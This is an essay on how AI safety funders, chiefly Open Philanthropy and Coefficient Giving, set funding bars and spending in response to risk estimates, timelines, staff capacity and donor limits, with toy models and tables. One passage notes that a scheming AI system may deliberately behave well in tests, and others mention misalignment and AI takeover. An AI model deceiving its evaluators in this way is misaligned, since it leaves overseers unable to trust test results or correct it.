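Whether a funder should hire a weaker grantmaker now or wait for a strong one depends on how much value the money loses in the meantime. Suppose the weaker hire would give away $30 million, doing 20% less good per dollar than a strong one. Her grants would do as much good as $24 million spent well. If the money loses 10% of its value in a year, it will still be worth $27 million when a strong grantmaker arrives, so the funder should wait. If it loses 30%, it will be worth only $21 million, and the funder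 should hire her now. If finding a strong grantmaker takes two years and the money loses 10% each year, it will be worth $24.3 million, so waiting will do about as much good as hiring her at the start.

Some delays look more like mistakes than careful choices. Hazell thought Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly in the past and perhaps still did. He estimated that its programme staff for global catastrophic risks had doubled from 2019 to 2022 and grown by another 2 to 2.5 times by the end of 2025. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making grants in the meantime.

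That fund expects to give away $40 million in 2026 with one member of staff. It can do so partly because it doesn't do all the work that Coefficient Giving's teams do, but it shows how much the amount granted per staff member can vary. In Open Philanthropy's early days, Berger recalls, approval consisted of an email to Cari Tuna. Staff later made many decisions on their own, until Tuna and Moskovitz became more involved again around 2024.

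In spring 2026, two Coefficient Giving staff members led a project to speed up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving says it has also shortened investigations and cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar. It approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. In May 2026, the grantmaker who had described slow approvals in 2025 added a note saying that the description was no longer accurate.

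Larger grants also let each grantmaker spend more, because a $20 million grant doesn't take twenty times as long to investigate as a $1 million grant. In the invented example, doubling the size of the ten renewals would raise the grantmaker's total from $26 million to $46 million without adding any work. Something like this seems to have happened at Coefficient Giving, which committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025. Its staff can't have grown nearly that fast, so each person must have been granting much more money than before.

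This suggests that much of the earlier limit came from how Coefficient Giving chose to work. The 2024 commenter who proposed giving away more dollars per hour was right that it was possible, though it isn't yet clear whether the faster grants are as good. When a reader asked why funders didn't simply investigate less thoroughly, Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, they were already less thorough than a year earlier. A less thorough investigation is more likely to miss a weak plan or a harmful side effect, and the results may take years to show. Large grants to familiar organisations are also the easiest to approve quickly, so a funder trying to save time may neglect small or unknown applicants.

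Staff time was still the main limit after these changes. Coefficient Giving had sped up partly because a wave of new donations might be coming, and partly because its leaders expected advanced AI soon. That expectation led it to accept quicker checks and fewer approvals, so how much staff time limited spending depended partly on its leaders' beliefs about AI.

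## How the funding bar and the money available bring risk back in

When funders say that strong grantees are scarce, they are comparing proposals with a funding bar that already reflects an estimate of the risk. A proposal can miss the bar because the work would be poor, or because the funder thinks the danger is too unlikely to justify the cost. In the second case, the same proposal would pass if the funder became worried enough. A funder that turns down many proposals for this reason is short of grantees partly because of its own estimate of the risk.

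### How many proposals lie just below the bar

Let q be the quality of a grant, meaning the good each dollar would do if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. The funder values the grant at p × q per dollar, and makes it if

pq ≥ b, which is the same as q ≥ b/p

where b is the bar. If b stays the same, doubling p halves the quality a grant needs. The limit on spending in the earlier model, C, would then rise with p instead of staying at $150 million.

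How much spending rises depends on which proposals the funder has been rejecting. As an invented example, suppose there are two pools of 100 proposals, and each proposal asks for $1 million. Each proposal's score is pq, and the funding bar is 1.

| Score at the original p | Score if p doubles | Proposals in pool A | Proposals in pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 5 | 40 |
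| Zero or less | Zero or less | 65 | 30 |

At the original p, a funder facing either pool would make 30 grants and could truthfully say that the other 70 proposals weren't good enough. Doubling p raises the number of grants to 35 in pool A and to 70 in pool B. An outsider who knew only that 30% of proposals had passed could not tell which would happen.

Smaller changes in p might not affect which grants are made in either pool. If p was originally 5%, the proposals that scored 0.7 would reach the bar if p rose to about 7.1%, and the best 30 would stay above it until p fell below 1.25%. Between those two figures, the funder would make the same 30 grants.

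The jump in pool B also matters less than its size suggests. After p doubles, the 40 new grants do 40 × 1.4 = 56 units of good, while the original 30 do 30 × 8 = 240. More than doubling the spending therefore increases the good done by less than a quarter. Since the extra $40 million would have done 40 units of good elsewhere, the net gain is only 16.

A higher p never justifies a grant that the funder expects to increase the risk, because it makes a negative score more negative. Doubling p, for example, turns −0.5 into −1. This applies to the policy work that Muehlhauser feared might backfire. But a large enough p could outweigh downsides unrelated to AI risk, such as embarrassment to the funder.

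Doubling p doesn't always double the value of a grant, either. A funder might believe that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and that each century it survives is worth v. Surviving this century is then worth v/r in total, counting the centuries that might follow. A grant that removes a share f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by fr, so it is worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. A funder who doubled their estimate of r for every century would have no reason to value the grant more, because the future it protects would probably be shorter. Doubling p does double the grant's value if the danger comes mostly from one transition to advanced AI, after which humanity is fairly safe.

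Real proposals might resemble either pool. Berger wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy's opportunities in global health and wellbeing were clustered around its bar, as in pool B. Those for reducing global catastrophic risks were more spread out, some far above the bar and others far below it, which is closer to pool A. He concluded that a small change in the bar would affect health spending much more than spending on catastrophic risks. If he was right, a moderately higher p would bring in few new AI grants. But he was describing AI and biosecurity together, and he gave no figures for the distribution.

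### What the last dollar would buy

All this takes b as given, but a funder has to base its bar on something. Open Philanthropy could save whatever it didn't spend, so it wanted each grant to do at least as much good as the money would do later. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, used "last dollar" to mean the money Open Philanthropy would give when its capital was running out.

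In 2015 the organisation's minimum standard was that a grant should look clearly better than giving the same money directly to extremely poor people. It could give away billions of dollars in such cash transfers at almost any time, so it had no reason to fund anything worse. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that most of its top charities were three to seven times as cost-effective as cash transfers, so they easily met the standard.

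A year later Karnofsky thought the last dollar might do better than those charities too. He imagined four ways in which billions of dollars' worth of much better opportunities might turn up:

- Open Philanthropy might decide that the far future mattered more than it had assumed.
- It might decide the same about animals.
- An outstanding cause, such as AI risk or biosecurity, might become able to use far more money.
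- Something might turn up that nobody had thought of.

Karnofsky gave each of the four possibilities a 10% chance and supposed that any of them would make the last dollar five times as good as a gift to GiveWell's top charities. The chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even if the last dollar were worthless in every other case, its expected value would be 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times that of the gift. He had very low confidence in this and expected to change his mind.

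Under his third possibility, a higher estimate of AI risk can raise the bar as well as the value of AI grants. If the last dollar would go to AI safety, the two effects cancel, as in the earlier model. Doubling p halves the quality a grant needs to clear the bar, but only if the last dollar would go to something unrelated to AI.

In January 2021 Cotra was trying to estimate how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove. Around then she gave an early figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The figure came from research into faster responses to new pathogens, and she considered it conservative, a minimum for what very large sums could achieve.

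By that standard, a $1 billion AI safety programme would have to cut the total risk by five in a million, which is one ten-thousandth of the AI risk if p is 5%, or one twenty-thousandth if p is 10%. Pathogen research is worth about the same whatever AI does, so by this standard a higher p would lower the quality that an AI grant needs. The standard is also extremely lenient. A $1 million grant that removed one ten-thousandth of the risk, like the one in the opening example, would exceed it by a factor of a thousand.

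Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have used a formula like this to choose its grants. In January 2023, Karnofsky wrote in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that ideally he would estimate each grant's value per dollar and compare it with the least valuable grant he would otherwise ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but the results never convinced him to depart from more informal judgements. He thought a formal method might still work if people spent much more time on it, but he preferred to spend that time finding and assessing grants.

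### Reserved and shared pots

The bar also depends on what else the money could fund. Some donors set aside a fixed sum only for AI risk, rank the proposals, and fund them in order until the money runs out. If every grant reduces the same risk, doubling p doubles all the scores and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same proposals get the money. The ranking could change if some grants aimed to stop terrorists misusing AI, others aimed to stop AI systems taking power, and the donor revised the probability of only one of these dangers.

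With a shared pot, p affects how the money is split. Say a funder has M dollars for AI safety and one other cause, both with logarithmic returns. If it spends x on AI, the total good is

pV ln x + W ln(M − x)

where W plays the same part for the other cause as pV does for AI. The funder should move money between them until the next dollar does equal good in each, so pV/x = W/(M − x). AI's share is therefore

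x/M = pV/(pV + W)

If the two weights are equal, AI gets half. Doubling p makes the weights two to one and raises AI's share to two-thirds. The proportional increase is larger for a funder that starts with little in AI.

| AI's share at the original p | AI's share if p doubles | Increase in AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 82% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |

AI spending never quite doubles, because cuts to the other cause start with its least valuable work. With a pot of $300 million and equal weights, the other cause's funding drops from $150 million to $100 million, and its next dollar then does 1.5 times as much good as before. The bar for AI grants rises by the same factor. A grant therefore needs three-quarters (1.5/2) of the quality it needed before, rather than the half it would need if the bar had stayed the same.

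Suppose the funder has $100 million and spends $30 million on the best AI proposals and $70 million on another cause with logarithmic returns, whose last dollar scores 1. When p doubles, the AI proposals that scored 0.7 score 1.4, so the funder starts moving money to them. After it has moved $n million, the other cause's last dollar scores 70/(70 − n). The funder should stop when that score reaches 1.4, at n = 20.

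| Source of the money | AI grants from pool A after p doubles | AI grants from pool B after p doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Outside uses of the money keep the same value | 35 | 70 |
| $100 million shared with another cause | 35 | 50 |
| $30 million reserved for AI | 30 | 30 |

Real funders don't move money this freely. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that the ideal gift to GiveWell's charities might change by more than $100 million a year depending on his current view of the last dollar, and that other donors and grantees could not plan around such changes. He called this whiplash. He proposed reviewing the split between causes about once a year, sticking to it in between, and making any cuts slowly. He was less worried about quick increases, since Open Philanthropy was spending less than its budget of 5% of available capital a year. But once a funder is using its whole budget, it can increase funding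 for one cause quickly only by cutting another quickly.

Existing commitments cause further delay. GiveWell (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had already committed about 75% of what it expected to spend on its own global health and wellbeing programmes in 2024.

Most of Good Ventures' money is available to both global health and wellbeing and global catastrophic risks, and at the end of 2022 Open Philanthropy began reviewing how to divide it. The review favoured putting additional money into catastrophic risks, if staff could find good enough grants. One reason was close to a change in p. Berger wrote that rapid progress in AI had led him to expect more transformative results from it and to think that avoiding bad outcomes was more important, though some of his colleagues had already expected such progress and were less surprised. He also thought a funder could achieve more, pointing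 to new legislation, high-level international meetings and government AI safety institutes. The remaining reasons were about money, including the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets and the loss of another large funder.

### When the money fell

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. Moskovitz, who co-founded the company, still owned a lot of its stock. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million that year to GiveWell's recommended charities, but later cut this support to $100 million a year. The money it cut didn't necessarily go to AI safety, because Open Philanthropy also planned to maintain or increase its own health and animal welfare programmes.

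The fall also led Open Philanthropy to roughly double its bar for global health and wellbeing, to about one extra year of healthy life for every $50.

Then FTX collapsed in November. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars in the long run, mostly to reduce catastrophic risks. According to Berger, losing it cut the expected future funding for this work by more than half. With logarithmic returns, halving a field's funding doubles the value of the next dollar, just as doubling p would. So Open Philanthropy had reason to value additional grants more than twice as highly as before, even if its estimate of the risk hadn't changed.

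It nevertheless raised its bar, because there was less money and more people were asking for it, some of whom had changed careers while FTX was funding the field. In November Karnofsky paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community, with exceptions mainly for urgent grants that seemed very likely to pass a higher bar. The pause had ended by about December, but he didn't announce this until late January.

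To set the new bar, Karnofsky and his colleagues:

1. ranked nearly all the grants that Open Philanthropy had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders, by asking which of any two they would keep if they could make only one;
2. assumed that these areas would get 30–50% of all Open Philanthropy's money, and worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years;
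3. divided the ranked grants into tiers, and chose a cut-off that would allow a sustainable rate of spending with room to grow.

The choice between 20 and 50 years made little difference. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a funder can spend about 8% of its starting capital every year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and said the final choice relied heavily on intuition.

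The staff didn't need a value for p in any of these steps. They treated the money as reserved and set the bar according to how much there was. A higher p could have justified a share larger than 30–50% in the second step, but Open Philanthropy was deciding the share separately.

About 40% of the money from the previous 18 months had gone to grants in the top four tiers, which would still qualify. Another 30% had gone to fifth-tier grants, which would qualify only under certain conditions, such as needing little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the money had gone to grants that would pass the new bar.

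That is hard to reconcile with Berger's later remark that these grants were widely spread out. Either the bar had risen a great deal, or much of the money had been going to grants that weren't far above the old bar. A reader asked Karnofsky whether a marginal grant now had to be two or three times as good, and he replied that he had no good answer because these grants were so hard to quantify. Another reader counted 142 grants in the period, worth about $235 million, and found that the ten largest made up more than half of the total. Moving one or two large grants to a different tier could therefore have changed the percentages substantially.

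Even an exact ranking of those grants would leave out the proposals Open Philanthropy rejected. Predicting the effect of a higher p would require knowing how many of those proposals had just missed the old bar.

Wytham Abbey shows how much the available money can affect a single decision. Open Philanthropy helped buy this Oxford building as a venue for workshops and conferences when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. After FTX collapsed, the grant would no longer have met Open Philanthropy's bar, even though the danger from AI hadn't become any smaller, and Open Philanthropy asked the building's owner, the charity Effective Ventures, to sell it. Berger regretted the damage the purchase did to other people's reputations, but he didn't think it was a big problem that the grant now fell below the bar. He thought that if all of a funder's grants still look good after its expected funding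 halves, it wasn't spending aggressively enough before.

Karnofsky expected total spending on these risks to stay level or rise despite the higher bar, because there were so many more good proposals. In 2024 Berger kept the higher bar while planning to double this spending. He estimated that the set of opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though growth may have slowed recently. At 50% a year, the set would double in about 21 months, so spending could double without a change in p or the bar.

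If the growth stopped, he said, Open Philanthropy would have to choose between lowering the bar for catastrophic risks and moving the money to other causes. It hadn't decided which. That is when p would matter most, because a funder that thought the danger was greater would have more reason to accept weaker proposals before moving the money to another cause.

### Money that can't go everywhere

By 2025 the main donor's long-term plans had also become a limit. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* said that Good Ventures was approaching the spending level that suited its founders' aim of giving away their wealth within their lifetimes, so Open Philanthropy put more effort into advising other donors. The limit evidently left room for AI safety to grow, since the organisation's commitments to it roughly tripled in 2026.

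But Good Ventures won't pay for everything Open Philanthropy's staff would like to support. In 2024 it withdrew from a few causes that had received less than 5% of its annual giving. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. It also claims that Open Philanthropy could typically offer other donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

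Open Philanthropy was trying to attract donors, so it had a reason to make these opportunities sound good. If the claim is even roughly right, some organisations well above the bar needed money while the biggest funder was short of good proposals. Good Ventures could double its estimate of the risk and still not fund the conservative groups, so one new donor with an ordinary level of concern could do much more for them.

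According to Open Philanthropy, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a research group has raised $2 million elsewhere and won't let Good Ventures supply more than half its budget, it can accept at most $2 million from Good Ventures, however worried Good Ventures becomes. Each extra dollar from another funder would let the group accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

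Policy groups have another reason to care who funds them, because their donors affect how people see them. A right-of-centre group gains from having recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy gains from having European ones.

The law also limits what foundations can spend on politics. As an American private foundation, Good Ventures can't pay for election campaigns and has little room to support lobbying. Individual donors can give to advocacy organisations that lobby. In the spring of 2026, some people in the field complained that research charities had plenty of money while these organisations were still very short of it, and urged individual donors to give to advocacy instead. They didn't list any good advocacy projects that had failed for lack of funds.

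In late 2024, Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff thought conservative policy work was limited by a shortage of projects, even though Good Ventures, the largest donor, was reluctant to fund it. They said other donors had millions of dollars available for this work, perhaps tens of millions, but years of searching had turned up only a few opportunities above the funding bar. A critic replied that the staff didn't know most of the people who could do the work, and that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged anyone from starting.

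The critic's second point is plausible. Somebody deciding whether to leave a job and found a policy group will want to know who might pay for its third year, and may not try if the largest donor has ruled itself out. Funders would then see few applicants and conclude that founders were scarce, even though a lack of dependable money had kept them away. Donors could test this by publicly promising several years of support for this kind of work and seeing whether better proposals arrived. They would need to keep the same bar throughout, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the field had improved or the donors had become less demanding.

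## How risk beliefs and timelines change what is funded and when

A funder that runs out of good grants for the year can still pay for training programmes, founder searches and more grantmakers to have more good grants to make later. Even if the total it spends this year doesn't depend on its risk estimate, how much it should spend on these does.

### What an extra dollar of capacity is worth

In the earlier model, the funder stops at its absorptive capacity, C, of $150 million. If the field could use one more dollar, that dollar would do pV/(C + k) of good in AI safety instead of λ elsewhere. The difference is the shadow price of capacity:

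pV/(C + k) − λ

With the same invented values, the shadow price is 200/170 − 1 = 0.18 if p is 5%, and 400/170 − 1 = 1.35 if p is 10%. The funder should therefore pay up to 18 cents at the lower estimate, and up to $1.35 at the higher one, on top of the dollar itself, to be able to place one more dollar well this year. Doubling p makes the shadow price nearly eight times as high, although the year's grants stay at $150 million.

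The jump is this big because 5% is only just above the 4.25% threshold, where extra capacity is worth nothing. Doubling p again, from 10% to 20%, less than triples the shadow price, to 3.71.

The shadow price falls as capacity grows, because each additional dollar does less good. At 5%, the funder would like to spend $30 million more than the field can use, and being able to do so would be worth about $2.5 million a year. At 10%, those figures rise to $230 million and about $112 million a year. Two funders with the same grant budget could therefore have good reason to spend very different amounts on recruitment.

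### Whether the capacity arrives in time

Training takes time to produce results. Suppose that $1 million of training in year 1 lets the field use an extra $0.5 million a year from year 2 onwards, and that safety work can no longer affect the outcome after some critical date. If that date is the start of year 3, the training adds only one year of extra work, or $0.5 million. If it is the start of year 6, the training adds $2 million, and if it is the start of year 12, it adds $5 million.

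The funder's gain is the extra work multiplied by the shadow price, and the funder can compare that gain with the $1 million cost. The table assumes that every year is like the one in the model.

| Critical date | Extra work by then | Gain if p = 5% | Gain if p = 10% | Lowest p at which the training is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | $0.5M | $0.09M | $0.68M | 12.8% |
| Year 6 | $2M | $0.35M | $2.7M | 6.4% |
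| Year 12 | $5M | $0.88M | $6.8M | 5.1% |

At 5%, the training never covers its cost. At 10%, it does so easily if the critical date is year 6 or 12, but not if it is year 3.

People often change their estimates of probability and timing together, since an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a funder used to expect the critical date in year 12 and put p at 5%, but now expects it in year 3 and puts p at 10%. Its estimate of the risk has doubled, yet the value of the training to it has fallen from $0.88 million to $0.68 million.

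Shorter timelines also increase the share of the extra work lost by waiting. If the critical date is year 6, delaying the training by two years halves the extra work, from $2 million to $1 million. If it is year 12, the same delay reduces the extra work by only a fifth. Coefficient Giving's claim that money now is worth more than money in two years is therefore strongest for a funder that expects transformative AI soon, but late enough for the training to have an effect.

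A funder can weigh several possible dates. If it thinks there is a two-thirds chance of year 3 and a one-third chance of year 12, it should expect the training to add $2 million of work, the same as if it were certain of year 6. A funder with a short median timeline can therefore reasonably pay for slow programmes, as long as it thinks later dates are still fairly likely.

Jacob Tsimerman's new institute for mathematicians hopes to hire 10 to 30 people by January 2027 and grow to 30 to 100 by that September, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028 if nobody slows development down. On that view, the September recruits would have only a few months to learn the subject and contribute. Cotra told 80,000 Hours the year before that AI would probably surpass the best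 human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. If she is right, the same recruits would have several years.

### Would funders have built capacity anyway?

One might object that these examples depend on a p close to the threshold, and that real funders value preventing a catastrophe so highly that they would pay for training at any plausible p. If V were ten times larger, the lowest values of p in the table would drop to about 1.3%, 0.6% and 0.5%. Even Carlsmith's low guesses of the risk in 2021 were about 1%, which would justify the training unless the critical date was very close.

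Open Philanthropy's history fits the objection. Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016 although he thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely. From 2018 the organisation had a team to build capacity for work on global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 hiring page, credits that team's earlier work with much of what the division has achieved. The page is an advertisement and gives no figures, but it suggests that the organisation was paying for capacity long before its recent alarm about timelines.

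Some reasons for building capacity don't depend on a change in a funder's own estimate of the risk. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects AI company employees to become very rich as their companies go public, and to find only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington ready to take their money. Giving those few groups too much could make them overreach and provoke a backlash, so he wants funders to prepare a wider range of groups first. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donations for much the same reason.

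The objection is weaker for decisions about how much capacity to buy. With the larger V, the shadow price is about 10.8 when p is 5% and 22.5 when p is 10%. Both funders would run a cheap fellowship, but the more worried one should be willing to pay about twice as much for each extra dollar the field can absorb. It might headhunt founders even where the other would find that too expensive.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports a similar result from a model of whether an AI company should get extra computing power for safety research by serving its customers less or by slowing its work on capabilities. The threshold for choosing between them is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% or 75%. But taking the computing power from customers lowers the risk by 11 percentage points in the first case and 24 in the second, so the same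 choice is worth much more to someone who is more worried.

An outsider would need to know what funders pay for each extra dollar of capacity to tell how much p matters to real programmes. Funders' announcements and job advertisements don't include that price.

### Kokotajlo's doubt

In January 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked Cotra how much it mattered for someone like him to study timelines. His median date for transformative AI was about 2032, while many of the people he hoped to persuade were closer to 2050. He sometimes thought that even persuading them all wouldn't change much, because people mostly chose their work by how important, neglected and solvable a problem was, and how well it suited them. But he also felt that anyone acting on the wrong date would probably make big strategic mistakes.

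Cotra answered that the difference would change Open Philanthropy's priorities. She accepted that it might have surprisingly little effect on many people's careers, but thought many others, especially those starting out, should change their plans substantially.

She also thought most large and persistent disagreements about timelines or risk came from people weighing the same considerations differently. Someone who knows a relevant fact or has built a better model can often persuade the other person quickly. Changing how someone weighs considerations usually takes long conversations, and an argument that persuades one person may not persuade another. A funder could therefore pay for a good deal of research into p or timelines without changing its staff's minds.

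Later remarks about individuals support Kokotajlo's doubt. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, told her podcast audience that many of them already believed AI could soon go very badly, but quite a few had the same plans for the coming year as five years before. Jurkovic complained that most nontechnical people in AI safety weren't doing work likely to be useful within 6 to 12 months. Both were urging people to change what they were doing, and neither counted how many already had.

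Meanwhile, expected timelines had shortened considerably. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the economist Ege Erdil as a good example of someone with long timelines because his median date for AI automating all remote work is 2045. That is earlier than the 2050 date that Kokotajlo had hoped to move people away from, although the two dates refer to slightly different things. According to Zvi's *AI #194*, by November 2026 Kokotajlo's baseline scenario put an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, in 2027. Zvi thought people had overreacted to the latest evidence and should also prepare for a world that still looks mostly normal in 2029.

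### A team for short timelines

Coefficient Giving changed its organisation as Cotra had predicted, though it took four years. In 2025 it launched a team called Short Timelines Special Projects to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Coefficient Giving's profile *Claire Zabel* says that Zabel, who leads the new team, ran the capacity-building team from 2018 to 2024.

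The new team relies less on grants than the others. It can do its own research, recruit founders, invest in companies, or bring together senior people working on related problems. When the team was hiring a chief of staff in late 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* listed some typical tasks. One was to show a proposal to 15 leading experts and redraft it using their comments. Another was to help choose between two projects for the next quarter and suggest a way to decide quickly.

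Coefficient Giving's other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across different timelines. The same hiring page also listed, as a possible task for a different chief of staff, a memo on how much of the division's work was a bet on short timelines and how to raise or lower that share. Its leaders were therefore treating the share as adjustable. The head of the division later wrote that most of the work was worth doing even if timelines were long, so a change of view about timelines should affect only part of the portfolio.

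Jurkovic's recommendations show what an extreme change of view would involve. He thinks nontechnical people should press AI companies to slow down or pause, lobby California's government to require it, and be ready to lobby in Washington if there is a major incident. For technical researchers outside the companies, he favours measuring AI progress and investigating dangerous behaviour. He doesn't list training programmes, which in the example above would add nothing before a critical date only a year away. Because the law limits Good Ventures' support for lobbying, a dollar from an individual donor might then be more useful than one from the foundation.

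Short timelines can also favour slow projects. Cotra wanted people to start early on anything with a long lead time that later AI couldn't speed up much. Her examples were physical equipment to defend against pandemics, and getting governments used to the idea that the United States and China might agree to slow AI down, which she thought would take years.

### Saving money for AI labour

A funder with a date in mind also has to decide how much money to keep for the last years before it. Cotra expected that once AI systems could automate much of AI research, philanthropists could buy large amounts of safety work from them, which would ease the shortage of researchers. If this period was six years away, she wanted to know whether Open Philanthropy was on track to spend a large share of its money on AI computing by then. It was already paying for many grantees' ChatGPT subscriptions. In Forethought's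 *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor also discuss why spending on AI labour during an intelligence explosion could be valuable.

This is a reason to save money, though the slow growth of organisations is a reason to spend it now. Saving is risky because the leading AI company might keep its best systems to itself, or charge more than any foundation could pay. Cotra suggested protecting against high prices by owning computer chips, or shares that rise with demand for them. The funder might also be unable to decide in time. Cotra doubted that Open Philanthropy's usual chain of approvals, which started with junior staff, would suit a decision to spend $1 billion.

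The savings could also shrink. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) considers the chance that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspects that several big safety donors are heavily exposed to AI. One person he consulted suggested this might not matter, because money would be worth much less if that happened. That could be true of money meant for an imminent emergency. But if the crash came from slower progress, newly trained researchers would also have more years to work, so training could become more valuable just as donors became less able to pay for it.

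### Which catastrophe the funder expects

Two funders can agree on the total risk and the timeline and still choose different grants. Suppose both put the total risk at 10%. One attributes 8 percentage points to misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and 2 points to people misusing AI. The other thinks the reverse. They are considering two hypothetical grants that cost the same. The alignment grant would remove one-thousandth of the misalignment risk, and the security grant would remove one five-hundredth of the misuse risk. To reduce total risk the most, the first funder would choose the alignment grant and the second would choose the security grant.

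| | Fall in risk if misalignment is 8% and misuse 2% | Fall in risk if misalignment is 2% and misuse 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment grant | 80 in a million | 20 in a million |
| Security grant | 40 in a million | 160 in a million |

If each funder can make only one grant, the two will choose differently. A funder that doubles both parts of its estimate will still make the same choice. It would choose another grant only if it changed its mind about where the danger comes from.

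The kind of misalignment a funder expects also affects what it funds. A funder that thinks AI systems are likely to scheme has more reason to support AI control, because a scheming system may deliberately behave well in tests. If it expects failures without scheming, better tests become a better investment, because ordinary tests should reveal more of those failures.

Cotra thought that if the companies' plan to use AI for safety research failed, the most likely reason would be that they hadn't directed enough of their AI to it, rather than that alignment had proved too hard. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign only 100 of them to safety. A funder who agreed with her might pay for work that gets companies to report how they divide their staff and computing power, while one who disagreed might put more into alignment research.

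Some grant programmes set out their concerns in advance. Shapira, in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, in which he was one of six recommenders on the main track, which mostly concerned extinction from AI. Three recommenders on a separate track looked for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and three on another looked for ways to use AI to help people with little power. A proposal to limit government use of AI might do well on the concentration-of-authority track and badly on the main one.

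A company's own products can also shape what it worries about. Thinking Machines, an AI company, had just released models that anyone can download and modify when it offered researchers up to $50,000 each in computing credits. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests, among other projects, training models to defend computers better with as little gain as possible in their ability to attack them.

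Beliefs this detailed long had little influence on Open Philanthropy's technical grants. Cotra recalls that from 2015 to 2022 most decisions depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. After FTX collapsed, she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, and she found it unsatisfying that nobody had worked out how each line of research would help prevent an AI takeover.

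She then tried to choose some grants by forming her own view of the problem, while handling renewals in the usual way. The main result was a detailed call for tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which led to $25 million in grants. A broader call for evidence about AI's effects on the world added $2–3 million. Both were largely attempts to learn how fast AI was advancing, so the first large sum she committed this way went toward improving beliefs about timing.

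Some people at funders doubt that this much thinking is worth the effort. Cotra sympathetically described their argument that a grantmaker will probably still be uncertain after months of work and still want to spread the money around, so they might as well take advice and spread it now. She replied that doing the work had changed the details of her decisions and let her help researchers find the most useful version of an idea. But she admitted that a critic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with far less effort.

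Forming more detailed beliefs therefore took up grantmaking time when Open Philanthropy had very little of it. Coefficient Giving has since advertised for senior researchers to model how AI might develop and identify the questions its decisions depend on. Hiring them would give grantmakers more time to make grants, although some people who could do this research would probably make good grantmakers too.

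## Whether spending followed risk beliefs, 2015 to 2026

Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety for more than ten years, long enough to compare its spending with its staff's beliefs about the risk. If the estimated risk had determined the budget, a big change in the estimate should have led to a big change in spending soon afterwards. The record is patchy, but spending does not appear to have followed this pattern closely.

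### Estimates and grants, year by year

The wider total in the table covers technical safety, security and field-building. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | What staff published | Technical safety grants | Wider total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years; a catastrophic accident not very likely | — | — |
| 2020 | Cotra: even odds of transformative AI by about 2050 | — | — |
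| 2021 | Carlsmith: about 5% risk by 2070. Karnofsky: even odds of transformative AI by 2060 | — | — |
| 2022 | Carlsmith: more than 10%. Karnofsky: little sympathy for anyone putting the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90% | ~$25M | — |
| 2023 | Carlsmith: 25% for scheming, a different question | ~$25M in part of the year | — |
| 2024 | — | $46M | $168M |
| 2025 | — | $157M | $351M |
| 2026 | Berger and the head of AI grantmaking: shorter timelines, without figures | — | Over $1B expected |

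Coefficient Giving published the wider totals in September 2026, starting with 2024. The technical figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its annual letter of March 2026, and those for 2022 and 2023 come from Cotra's hiring post. The two columns don't form one continuous series, because much of the almost sevenfold increase from the technical figure of $25 million in 2023 to the wider total of $168 million in 2024 would come from counting more kinds of work. The description of the wider total doesn't mention policy, so it may leave out much of what the governance team funds.

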